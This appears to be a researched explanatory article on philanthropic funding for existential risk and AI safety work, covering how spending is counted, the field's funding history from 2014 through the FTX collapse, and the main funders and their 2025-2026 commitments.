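# Philanthropic funding for existential risk reduction compared with investment in risky technologies

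## What is being compared, and how is the money counted?

Philanthropic funding for existential risk reduction is money that foundations and individual donors give to lower the chance of human extinction or a comparably final disaster. It pays for research on AI safety, efforts to prevent engineered pandemics, work on nuclear policy, and training for people entering these fields. A few wealthy donors supply most of it. Companies, investors and states put far larger sums into the technologies that many people in the field regard as the main sources of danger, especially advanced AI but also biotechnology and nuclear weapons. People who want more spending on safety often quote the ratio between the two amounts, which can vary by a factor of several hundred depending on what they count.

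### The basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could cause human extinction or "permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*). A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm, whether or not humanity would recover. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* compares two hypothetical nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people before civilisation recovers and one that kills everybody. The second is about 1% worse if only people now alive count, but far worse if future generations count too, because none of them will exist. Many funders use the broader category, so a grant for "catastrophic risk" may pay for work that has little bearing on extinction.

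AI safety is technical and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. It includes alignment (getting systems to act as their makers intend) and control (safeguards that prevent disaster even if alignment fails). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building them.

Many existential risk funders come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good. Its adherents rank problems by how much good an extra unit of money or work would do on each, a practice called cause prioritisation. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice on this basis, has published many of the best-known spending comparisons. The largest funder of 80,000 Hours has been Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.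 This connection is relevant when judging the comparisons, but it does not make them wrong.

### Why neglectedness made spending figures matter

A problem is neglected, in this vocabulary, when it receives few resources relative to its size. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which credits Coefficient Giving with the original idea, splits the good done by an extra dollar into three factors:

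- Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying these factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Spending data are used to calculate neglectedness. An extra $1 million enlarges a field that receives $10 million a year by 10%, but a $1 billion field by only 0.1%. If two problems are equally large and respond equally to a given percentage increase in funding, the extra money therefore does 100 times as much good in the smaller field.

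This relies on diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so later funding goes to worse ones. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of a field's budget buys roughly the same progress, whether the doubling costs $10 million or $1 billion. Its scoring scale therefore gives 12 points to a problem on which the world spends $100,000 a year or less, and takes away two points for each tenfold increase in spending, reaching zero at $100 billion.

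People who reason this way treat a small budget as a reason to give. An 80,000 Hours table with figures from around 2017 listed annual spending of $10 million on AI safety research, $1.3 trillion on luxury goods and $1.5 trillion on global research and development. All the figures were "highly approximate", but the gap between AI safety and the other two was so wide that precision hardly mattered.

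It does matter why the budget is small. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only if other people neglect the problem for bad reasons. Ageing receives little direct research money partly because many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about, which is a good reason. For existential risk, 80,000 Hours offers an economic explanation. Safety from global catastrophe is a public good, so a country that pays for it protects everyone. The United States has about 5% of the world's population, so Americans would receive about 5% of the benefit of whatever they spent, and every other country has a similarly weak incentive to spend. Future generations would gain most but can neither vote nor pay. This is a good reason to expect too little spending, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall is or whether another million dollars could be spent usefully.

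Effective altruists also disagree about what "neglectedness" means. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic entry *Neglectedness* defines it as the amount of resources that a problem now receives. The entry adds, citing Saulius Šimčikas, that a cause can be too neglected, because someone must first spend resources setting up a field from nothing. A post called *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* instead defines neglectedness as how much good one more person would do. A spending figure measures neglectedness under the forum entry's definition, but is only evidence of it under the post's, where someone still has to show that an extra person would achieve something.

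### Drawing the boundary around a problem

Narrowly defined problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than "global health" because it is an unusually promising part of that field, according to 80,000 Hours, which warns that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. Definitions could skew a comparison between research on controlling advanced AI and everything that companies spend on data centres in the same way.

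The estimates in 80,000 Hours' current ranking show how much a funding ratio can depend on which spending is counted. Climate change received $6–10 billion a year in philanthropic money as of 2024, and pandemic prevention about $1 billion, so climate received six to ten times as much. Total climate finance is about $1.6 trillion a year, while spending that would help against the worst pandemics is probably under $10 billion, which puts the ratio above 160. If all spending on disease outbreaks is counted instead, around $130 billion in 2024, the ratio falls to about 12.

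80,000 Hours prefers the narrower pandemic figure because most outbreak money goes to things like vaccines for known diseases, which would not stop a novel engineered pathogen. This choice is defensible, but nobody has sorted the $1.6 trillion of climate finance by relevance to civilisational collapse, so the ratio of 160 compares pandemic funding filtered for relevance with unfiltered climate funding. The organisation's chart reduces this mismatch by counting only government and grant money, which gives about $100 billion for climate and, on a deliberately high estimate, $10 billion for catastrophic pandemics.

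The post *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* proposes dividing the money even more finely, by solution, because a well-funded problem may have a good solution that receives little funding. Pandemics are an example, as 80,000 Hours guesses that the measures most useful against the worst cases receive under $100 million a year. The drawback is that whoever does the count must first decide which solutions are good, so the total depends on that judgement.

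Some useful work on a problem also comes from people who are not trying to solve it. For example, general biomedical research has probably done more about ageing than anti-ageing research has. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect effort out of its spending figure and lowers the problem's solvability score to compensate. The spending figure quoted on its own does not include this correction.

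### From a $10 billion stake to a $20 million payment

Suppose a fictional Larkfield Foundation owns shares in a technology company, worth $10 billion at the company's latest valuation. In January, Larkfield pledges to spend $1 billion over ten years on reducing catastrophic risks. In June, its board approves a $100 million award to a research institute, payable over five years. In December, the institute receives the first instalment of $20 million. Four reporters could each publish a different, accurate figure for Larkfield that year.

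Now suppose that the industry whose risks worry Larkfield spends $100 billion in the same year.

| Kind of money | Larkfield's figure | Industry spending divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| Stake: value of assets it holds | $10 billion | 10 |
| Pledge: money it has promised | $1 billion | 100 |
| Approved grant: money it has formally awarded | $100 million | 1,000 |
| Disbursement: money it has paid | $20 million | 5,000 |

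Only the last row sets one year's payments against one year's spending. The stake is accumulated wealth, and it depends on a share price. If the company's valuation halved, Larkfield would lose $5 billion on paper and the institute's instalment would stay the same. The pledge and the award are flows, but over ten years and five, so they come to $100 million and $20 million a year. (The award and the payment agree here only because the instalments are equal.)

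Which figure to use depends on the purpose. Estimating how many people the field can employ this year requires disbursements. An institute can plan around approved grants, and a donor's stake gives some idea of what the donor could do if it chose. Adding one donor's stake to another's pledge and a third's cash gives a misleading total.

Real funders report in all these ways. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from an online platform for charitable grants, notes that the OpenAI Foundation's one-year goal of $1 billion counts approved agreements, not cash. Totals in public grant lists can also change. Within two weeks in September 2026, one Coefficient Giving fund's listed total for 2025 fell from $97 million to about $85 million, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified grants. Some gifts are not money at all. In October 2026 the chipmaker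 NVIDIA promised British safety researchers computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years. That valuation may differ from what the computing time costs NVIDIA or what the researchers would have paid for it.

### Whose spending counts

A total for philanthropy leaves out safety research funded by governments, through institutes and science agencies, and by AI companies, which employ their own safety researchers. Google DeepMind, for example, has a team that studies how AI models work internally, and the team's salaries will not appear in a list of charitable grants. Leaving out company work understates the effort, but it is hard to decide which company work qualifies, because teaching a model to follow instructions reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell.

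Some funds combine government, philanthropic and corporate money. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs an Alignment Project worth over £27 million, whose backers include foundations as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Manifund found no published breakdown by funder, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is philanthropic.

Investment in technology can also be counted in several ways. Capital expenditure, or capex, is company spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, some of which will run ordinary cloud services unrelated to frontier AI. Research and development spending is more closely tied to building new systems, but companies seldom split it by project. Private investment is money that investors pay for shares, which a company may spend years later. 80,000 Hours cites both a running total (roughly $94 billion raised by OpenAI, Anthropic and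 xAI by October 2025) and a forward commitment (around $1 trillion of planned spending by OpenAI alone). Like Larkfield's stake and its pledge, neither figure is a year's expenditure, so a fair comparison would not set either against a single year of grants.

### Counting the same dollar twice

Many donors give through intermediaries, so adding up reported grants can count the same money twice. Suppose Larkfield had sent its $20 million to a specialist fund, which kept $2 million for its own costs and future grants and passed $18 million to research groups. Larkfield would report $20 million in grants and the fund would report $18 million. Adding the two gives $38 million, although only $20 million left a donor's account. Another intermediary would inflate the total further.

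Manifund warns that its own table may count some money twice. The table lists both Coefficient Giving and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that Coefficient supports and that now makes grants itself. The fund AISTOF also makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund judges that the overlap should not substantially change the overall picture, which is plausible while the intermediaries remain small compared with the largest donor. The overlap matters more when counting the field's independent funders. Coefficient made BlueDot a three-year grant in 2025, and BlueDot made nearly all its own grants in 2026, so any growth between the two annual totals may partly be the same money counted again.

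Regranting can attach several names to one grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes a programme in which donors give to a platform and chosen individuals decide where the money goes. Four people are named on an August 2023 grant of $143,000 that started the research group Timaeus. A carelessly compiled database could record that grant under the original donors, the platform and each of the four people.

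A compiler can avoid double counting by recording all money at the same point in the chain. This can be when it leaves the original donor, which shows where the field's resources come from, or when it reaches the people who do the work, which shows how much the field can spend. Either total is sound if the compiler subtracts transfers between funders. Doing so requires grant-level records, which several of the larger funders do not publish in full.

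Double counting also inflates the investment side. For example, an investor might buy $1 billion of shares in an AI developer, which pays the money to a cloud company for computing. The cloud company then spends it on chips. The same $1 billion appears in private investment, the developer's costs and the cloud company's capex, so adding the three figures gives $3 billion of "AI spending". The error can be larger than in philanthropy because the money passes through more transactions.

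### What makes a technology "risky"?

Calling one column "risky technology" makes an assumption that many of the people funding that technology would reject. 80,000 Hours says that most new technologies bring huge benefits and compares invention to a bet that usually wins. It cites a 2017 survey in which the median AI researcher gave human-level AI a 45% chance of a good or extremely good outcome in the long run, a 10% chance of a bad one, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad one, such as extinction. Someone with those beliefs could both invest in AI and worry about it. Some funders support both kinds of work, so the identity of the funder is a poor guide to what the money is for. Open Philanthropy (2025), for example, explained in a newsletter why it funds work to harness AI's benefits as well as work to mitigate its risks.

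The label "risky technologies" also covers three quite different technologies. Private companies build most frontier AI, and they sell it for uses that range from programming to medicine. Universities, drug companies and government laboratories develop biotechnology, and the techniques that might let someone design a pathogen overlap with those used to produce vaccines and detect outbreaks. States build nuclear weapons, and defenders of these weapons claim one main benefit, deterring war. A dollar invested in biotechnology mostly buys things that nearly everyone wants, so it would be odd to count it together with a dollar spent on warheads.

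The evidence of danger also differs. Nuclear weapons exist in large numbers and have come close to use; President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "between one in three and even". In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord published estimates, which he called very rough, of the chance that various risks would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. He gave about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims. Nuclear war ranks lowest of the three despite its record because most of humanity would probably survive even a terrible one. The case that AI could end human control rests on reasoning about systems more capable than any that existed when Ord wrote, and 80,000 Hours concedes that people who choose to study these risks are likely to give high estimates. Someone who accepts Ord's numbers will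 see AI as the area where investment most needs to be matched by spending on safety, while someone who trusts only demonstrated harm would give priority to nuclear weapons and could read the same spending figures without finding AI safety especially short of money.

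## How did philanthropic funding for existential risk work begin and grow up to 2024?

In 2014, two institutes did almost all the world's work on AI safety, and together they spent about $1.75 million on it. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with money the technology writer James Martin had given the university. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit founded in 2000, relied on donations from individuals, several of them from the technology industry. The spending figure comes from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a budget survey published by the Centre for Effective Altruism.

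By 2022, Open Philanthropy alone was awarding about $73 million a year for AI safety. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million on all its activities, more than the best-known estimate of what all effective altruists together put into AI safety in 2019.

### Elon Musk's gift and the 2015 grant programme

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded by volunteers in 2014, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Shortly afterwards, Elon Musk announced that he would give FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. CSER (2015), a Cambridge University centre for the study of existential risk that Musk advised, reported that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as law and economics. FLI then invited proposals. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains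 Beneficial*, reported that nearly 300 applicants responded and that FLI planned to award about $7 million to 37 teams.

Sources give the size of this programme as either $10 million or $7 million. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that Musk pledged $10 million, of which up to $6 million was for the first round, payable at $2 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, bringing the maximum for that round to about $7 million. FLI held back the other $4 million of Musk's pledge for later work.

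It is harder to confirm that Musk paid the whole pledge. FLI's tax filings, in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, show contributions of $2.1 million in 2015 and a total of about $10.4 million from 2015 through 2018. These figures are consistent with a gift paid in instalments, but they cover all donors, and the filing summaries don't name any, so we can't tell how much Musk gave.

Open Philanthropy joined the round because its staff concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. They had read the first-round applications with help from a technical adviser, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The round was also the field's first formal call for proposals, and they wanted academics to feel that applying had been worth the effort. They thought the biggest risk was that the research might contribute nothing useful.

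Organisers told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought the pressure on budgets might have contributed to the withdrawals and might partly explain why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier systems.

Funders and applicants belonged to the same small circle. Open Philanthropy disclosed that MIRI's executive director shared a house with two analysts at GiveWell, the charity evaluator where Open Philanthropy began, and that his predecessor at MIRI by then worked for GiveWell. Such ties were almost unavoidable in a field with two main institutes, but they meant that few of the people judging its early grants were outsiders.

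### How Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn became regular funders

Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist who had run the couple's giving since 2011. According to Forbes India, Tuna first spent a year interviewing hundreds of experts. Many told her to fund causes she was passionate about, but she looked for large, neglected problems where philanthropy could make progress. The couple's grant-making team worked within GiveWell until 2017, when it became a separate organisation.

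AI risk became one of the team's priorities in March 2015. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work, had at first doubted that AI was a catastrophic threat comparable to pandemics, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. By September 2016 Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million for work on AI risk. A $5.5 million grant that year helped launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI, then a young nonprofit laboratory.

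By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given about $2.6 billion to all causes since 2017, of which roughly $307 million, or 12%, went to AI safety. Its annual totals varied widely because it often awarded several years' money at once. In 2021, for example, it gave the Berkeley centre another $11 million to spend over five years.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and one of FLI's founders, became a second source of funding. *Timeline of AI safety* records that in 2017 he funded a grants programme at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports researchers. In 2019 the Survival and Flourishing Fund began making grants, mostly with Tallinn's money. By mid-2023 the fund had given AI safety projects about $30 million, including $7 million in 2022 and $13 million in its first round of 2023.

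The Long-Term Future Fund, which effective altruists launched in 2017, supported much smaller projects than Open Philanthropy did. Its median grant was $23,000, enough for a few months of one person's work, compared with $265,000 for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants. About 40% of the fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, so it was only partly a separate source. By then researchers could apply to several funds, but much of the money behind those funds came from two fortunes.

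### Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) received $482,000 in contributions in 2020. The next year Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency usually valued at $665.8 million. That figure appears in InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, an entry on a conservative watchdog site. FLI's own *Finances* describes the gift as unconditional and Buterin as its "largest donor by far", but does not state a sum. The best available check is the 2021 tax filing, which records $670.5 million in contributions from all donors. That total is consistent with the usual figure but does not isolate Buterin's share.

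FLI never had that much to spend, because it recorded net losses on asset sales of $123.6 million in 2021 and $90.0 million in 2022. Its net assets before the gift were only $2.4 million, so nearly all the losses must have come from the donated cryptocurrency. Subtracting the losses from the 2021 contributions leaves about $457 million, roughly two-thirds of the contributions' value when received.

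FLI's filing for 2022 shows expenses of $379 million, five times what Open Philanthropy awarded for AI safety that year, but most of this was probably a transfer into an endowment rather than money reaching researchers. InfluenceWatch reports that FLI turned most of the gift into an endowment, and FLI says that it drew on endowment funds to cover its 2025 spending. The organisation that files the tax returns had net assets of just $5.1 million at the end of 2024, so the endowment probably sits in a separate legal entity. FLI's expenses in 2023 and 2024, $16.3 million and $17.4 million, are a better guide to the scale of its work.

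### Three attempts to measure AI safety spending

The survey that produced the 2014 figure counted the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. It assigned money to the year the work took place, not the year a donor announced the grant, so it counted none of FLI's 2015 awards in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. It included company researchers at a cost of roughly $300,000 each. It excluded policy work on near-term AI and academic work on neighbouring subjects, such as checking that software behaves as specified.

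On this basis, spending rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. By then, more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* forecast $10.5 million for 2017 and called the figure "a very loose guess". Later writing has cited the survey for a 2017 total of about $9 million, but that number doesn't appear in it. Its budget lines for 2017 add up to about $10 million, or $9 million without a $1 million guess for the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills. Leaving out that guess may explain the lower number.

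Part of the measured growth came from higher salaries. Several researchers moved from MIRI and FHI to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and such a move could raise a person's recorded cost about tenfold without any comparable change in their research.

80,000 Hours produced the next widely used figure, about $40 million for 2019. It drew on Open Philanthropy's grants database and covered money from effective altruists, so it excluded companies' own safety teams and publicly funded academics. Toby Ord's estimate for 2020 was still uncertain, ranging from $10 million to $50 million for reducing AI risk.

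A 2023 overview on the Effective Altruism Forum combined the grant databases of the main effective altruist funds. Its figures for 2022 were about $73 million from Open Philanthropy, $32 million from the FTX Future Fund, $7 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $5 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The total of about $117 million double-counts a small amount that Open Philanthropy gave to the Long-Term Future Fund. The overview's main chart removed that overlap. It also left out companies, universities and individual donors.

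The overview separately estimated that those other sources provided about $45 million in 2023. Companies accounted for $32 million of this, with a range of $19–54 million. The overview reached that figure by guessing the size of each company's safety team, multiplying by a typical salary, and doubling the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. The estimate for academia was the least certain, ranging from $220,000 to $64 million depending on how much loosely related research is counted. The overview settled on $11 million for universities, including $10 million from a US National Science Foundation programme. Open Philanthropy had supplied a quarter of that programme's two-year budget, so the overview may count some of its money twice.

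| Estimate | Total | When money counts | Company safety teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* | $1.75 million (2014) to $6.56 million (2016); forecast of $10.5 million (2017) | When the work happens | Included |
| 80,000 Hours | About $40 million (2019) | From grant records | Left out |
| 2023 overview, four funds | About $117 million (2022) | When a fund awards a grant | Left out; estimated separately |

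Taken as a single series, these totals show spending growing 67-fold between 2014 and 2022, partly because the methods changed. In 2017, the first survey forecast $10.5 million for the whole field, while Open Philanthropy awarded $30 million to OpenAI alone. A chart of awards would therefore show at least three times as much for 2017 as a chart of work done, even if both were accurate. In contrast, leaving out company teams lowers the later totals, and by more each year as those teams grew. Buterin's gift would far outweigh everything else if it were counted on receipt, but it is absent from the 2023 chart, which covered grants from other funds.

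The field grew many times over, since Open Philanthropy's 2022 awards alone were more than ten times the field's 2016 total. The published estimates do not support a precise annual growth rate.

### The FTX Future Fund, February to November 2022

Sam Bankman-Fried said he intended to give away most of the fortune he had made from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange he co-founded. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Bankman-Fried was its main donor, with large contributions from three colleagues, according to CryptoGlobe's *Billion Dollar Philanthropy FTX Announces New Fund to Improve Humanity's Long-Term Prospects* (2022). The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism*, a forum post written in response, estimated that Open Philanthropy and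 GiveWell together were giving about $400 million a year to all causes, and remarked that the new fund would have "a lot of financial power for a single organization".

The fund moved quickly. By late June 2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and it expected to make another $25 million soon. It used three channels:

- Its own staff chose 25 projects, worth about $73 million.
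- More than 100 outside "regrantors" received budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to award at their discretion. They and a group of grant recommenders accounted for 168 awards worth $31 million. The fund screened each proposal for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours.
- An open call lasted three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications. The fund accepted 69 of them, about 4%, at a cost of $27 million.

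Of the fund's $132 million, $20 million went to AI and $30 million to biological risk and recovery from catastrophe, the areas people most associate with the fund. The largest category, at $34 million, was effective altruism, and the fund also supported economic growth and the careers of talented individuals. Counting all of it as existential risk funding would therefore greatly overstate the amount.

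It is unclear how much the fund actually paid out. Its June total combined grants with investments and counted commitments rather than payments. The forum's entry on the *Future Fund* puts its lifetime grants at around $100 million, less than the fund had reported by June. The $32 million for AI safety in the 2023 overview covers awards up to August, and some grantees may never have received the money.

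FTX ran out of money in November 2022, after customers rushed to withdraw deposits. The fund's five-person team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned on 10 November. They wrote in an open letter that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

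The letter did not say how many grantees would lose money or how much. Organisations that had hired staff or signed leases because they had been awarded a grant had to find the money elsewhere, while others in the same position were also looking. Applicants still waiting for a decision never received one.

Recipients could also lose money they had already been paid. A bankrupt company's estate can try to recover payments made before the collapse, and many recipients had to return donations from FTX's final three months. Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed several effective altruist projects, gave back more. *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* puts its settlement at $26,786,503, equal to everything the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

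### What the collapse taught about relying on one donor

The Future Fund had itself been a move towards having several large donors, which is the obvious lesson to draw from its failure. Open Philanthropy supplied about 62% of the AI safety money that the 2023 overview attributed to the main funds for 2022, compared with about 86% if the Future Fund is excluded. The Future Fund's failure pushed the field back towards Open Philanthropy, its older backer. Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* quotes charity accounts that list individual donors and Open Philanthropy as the main sources of income over the period.

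Grantees had seen advantages in a second funder besides insurance. In the discussion under the resignation letter, a representative of Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, explained why it had accepted the fund's money despite doubts about Bankman-Fried's honesty. Taking the money left more of Open Philanthropy's budget for others, and Lightcone expected the new donor to allow it more independence. However, it chose a different lender for a property loan because a long relationship with FTX seemed riskier than a grant. Another participant suggested that grantees publicly state any reservations about a donor when they take the money, so that accepting it would not look like an endorsement.

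These responses concern how closely an organisation should tie itself to a donor and how much it should ask about the donor's character. They wouldn't have helped a grantee that trusted the fund and had already spent its first instalment. Cash reserves would have helped, as would a rule against hiring people before the money to pay them had arrived. Both are difficult for small groups, and funders don't always like a grantee to hold a year's budget unspent.

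Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to mark its change into an organisation for many donors. Forbes India reports that other donors committed more than $200 million to its initiatives that year. The two pooled funds the article describes were for reducing lead poisoning and promoting economic growth, so the new money did not necessarily make AI safety less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna.

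Adding donors also protects a field less when their fortunes rise and fall together. Cryptocurrency paid for both Buterin's gift and the Future Fund. It also brought MIRI a run of donations when prices rose in 2017, and $15.6 million from an anonymous donor in 2021. A fall in cryptocurrency prices could therefore reduce giving from all of these donors at once.

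## Who funds the work now, and how much do they give?

If every forecast in Manifund's funder bulletin comes true, thirteen funders will give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, up from about $0.57 billion in 2025. The bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026, mixes approved awards with targets, plans and extrapolations from part of a year, so the table below gives the basis for each 2026 figure. "Est." marks amounts Manifund estimated from partial evidence.

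| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast of commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 (est.) | Grants it was finalising in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target in old hiring materials |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit of its plan |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | Its plan for the year's end |
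| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Recommendations from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected total of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 (est.) | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 (est.) | Calls for proposals, awards not announced |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 (est.) | Ten months' grants, extended to a year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | 10 (est.) | €50 million pledge over three to seven years |
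| Manifund | 6 | 8 (est.) | Ten months' donations, extended to a year |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 4 | Remaining money and new fundraising |
| **Sum, before removing overlaps** | **566** | **1,852** | |

The totals treat missing figures as zero. Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, raised and deployed over $30 million in its first 18 months, and some of that should probably count toward 2025.

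These sums leave out several smaller givers. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 list has eight grants totalling $7.08 million, and Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports just over $1 million for work on frontier AI risks. Neither would change the sums much. The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, which would have made it one of the larger funders, but the plan seems not to have gone ahead and is no longer on its website.

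### What lies behind Coefficient Giving's $1 billion

Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving, $409 million, combines two public grant lists, with $324.3 million from its AI fund and $85.0 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks generally. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. This is more than the total on the AI fund's public list, so that list must omit some AI grants. It is also less than Manifund's total, which may therefore include money for other work.

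The $1 billion expected in 2026 may cover more than AI safety. Manifund took the figure from a statement about catastrophic risks in general, and a Coefficient Giving job advertisement also gives an expected total of about $1 billion for the AI and biosecurity funds together. But according to the September 2026 post, Coefficient is on track to commit over $1 billion to its AI work, not counting more than $150 million for biosecurity so far that year. The post is probably the better guide because it separates the two fields. It also reports $352 million of AI commitments in August alone. If the $1 billion does include biosecurity, AI safety would receive closer to $850 million.

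The public database can't settle the question because it omits most of Coefficient's giving for 2026. It lists only $287 million for the year across the two funds, less than the August commitments. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant is missing, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Manifund also found no entry for more than $70 million awarded to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not share their makers' aims.

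These are commitments, many of them for several years. Redwood's money is for two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is for three. Coefficient made most of its catastrophic risk grants above $20 million in 2026, so the jump in commitments probably overstates how much the work grew that year.

AI's share of Coefficient's budget has also grown, from about 12% between 2017 and 2023 to roughly a third of just over $1 billion in 2025. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion to all causes in 2026, which would put AI's share at about half.

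### How firm are the other figures?

Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors. A staff member wrote that it directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total. A later job posting put the figure at over $75 million, but that covers all of Longview's causes, including nuclear weapons policy. Longview aimed to direct $200 million in 2026, according to hiring materials it has since taken down. Its later posting said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger".

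Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, says it will give "up to $100m in total" in 2026. That maximum covers all its focus areas, including animal welfare and democracy, so it should give less than that to AI safety.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures are better documented, though they too include some work outside AI. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1.5 million for SecureDNA and $754,000 for SecureBio, both of which work on biosecurity. It also separates the $34.33 million recommended that year by how close the money was to reaching anybody:

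- $6.15 million had already gone out as early grants.
- About $18.5 million was awaiting payment.
- $9.71 million took the form of matching pledges, which the fund would pay only if the recipients raised money elsewhere.

When the fund announced its 2025 total, it had paid less than a fifth of that amount, and more than a quarter of the total depended on other donors.

Manifund expects AISTOF, a pooled fund for time-sensitive grants run by the former BlackRock portfolio manager JueYan Zhang, to give $40 million in 2026, which looks high. The estimate in Manifund's own grants database is $25 million, and AISTOF says it has raised more than $30 million in all, though that figure may be out of date. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, closed three calls for AI safety proposals in 2026 but had announced no winners by 1 November, so some of its expected $20 million may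 not be awarded until 2027.

Funding forecasts can also be too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20–40 million across all its 2026 rounds but recommended $63.13 million in the main round alone.

### How much of the field depends on one funder?

Coefficient supplied about 72% of the 2025 total and would supply 54% of the 2026 total. Using Coefficient's own 2025 figure of $351 million instead of Manifund's lowers that year's share only slightly, to 69%. Economists sometimes express concentration as the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same level of concentration (one divided by the sum of the squared shares). By this measure, the thirteen funders in the table were equivalent to 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 and would be equivalent to 3.0 in 2026.

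The apparent fall in concentration depends heavily on money that other funders have yet to commit. If Coefficient gave $1 billion and everyone else gave half their expected total, its share would be 70%, almost the same as in 2025. Coefficient's share would be 62% without the OpenAI Foundation, which had published no list of its AI grants by 1 November. But it would be about 50% if Coefficient's $1 billion includes $150 million for biosecurity.

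Overlaps between rows affect the sum less than these uncertainties do. Even if Coefficient paid for all of BlueDot's grants in 2026, subtracting those grants, AISTOF's $2.8 million of grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund's roughly $2 million for Lightcone Commons would remove about $16 million, under 1% of the sum.

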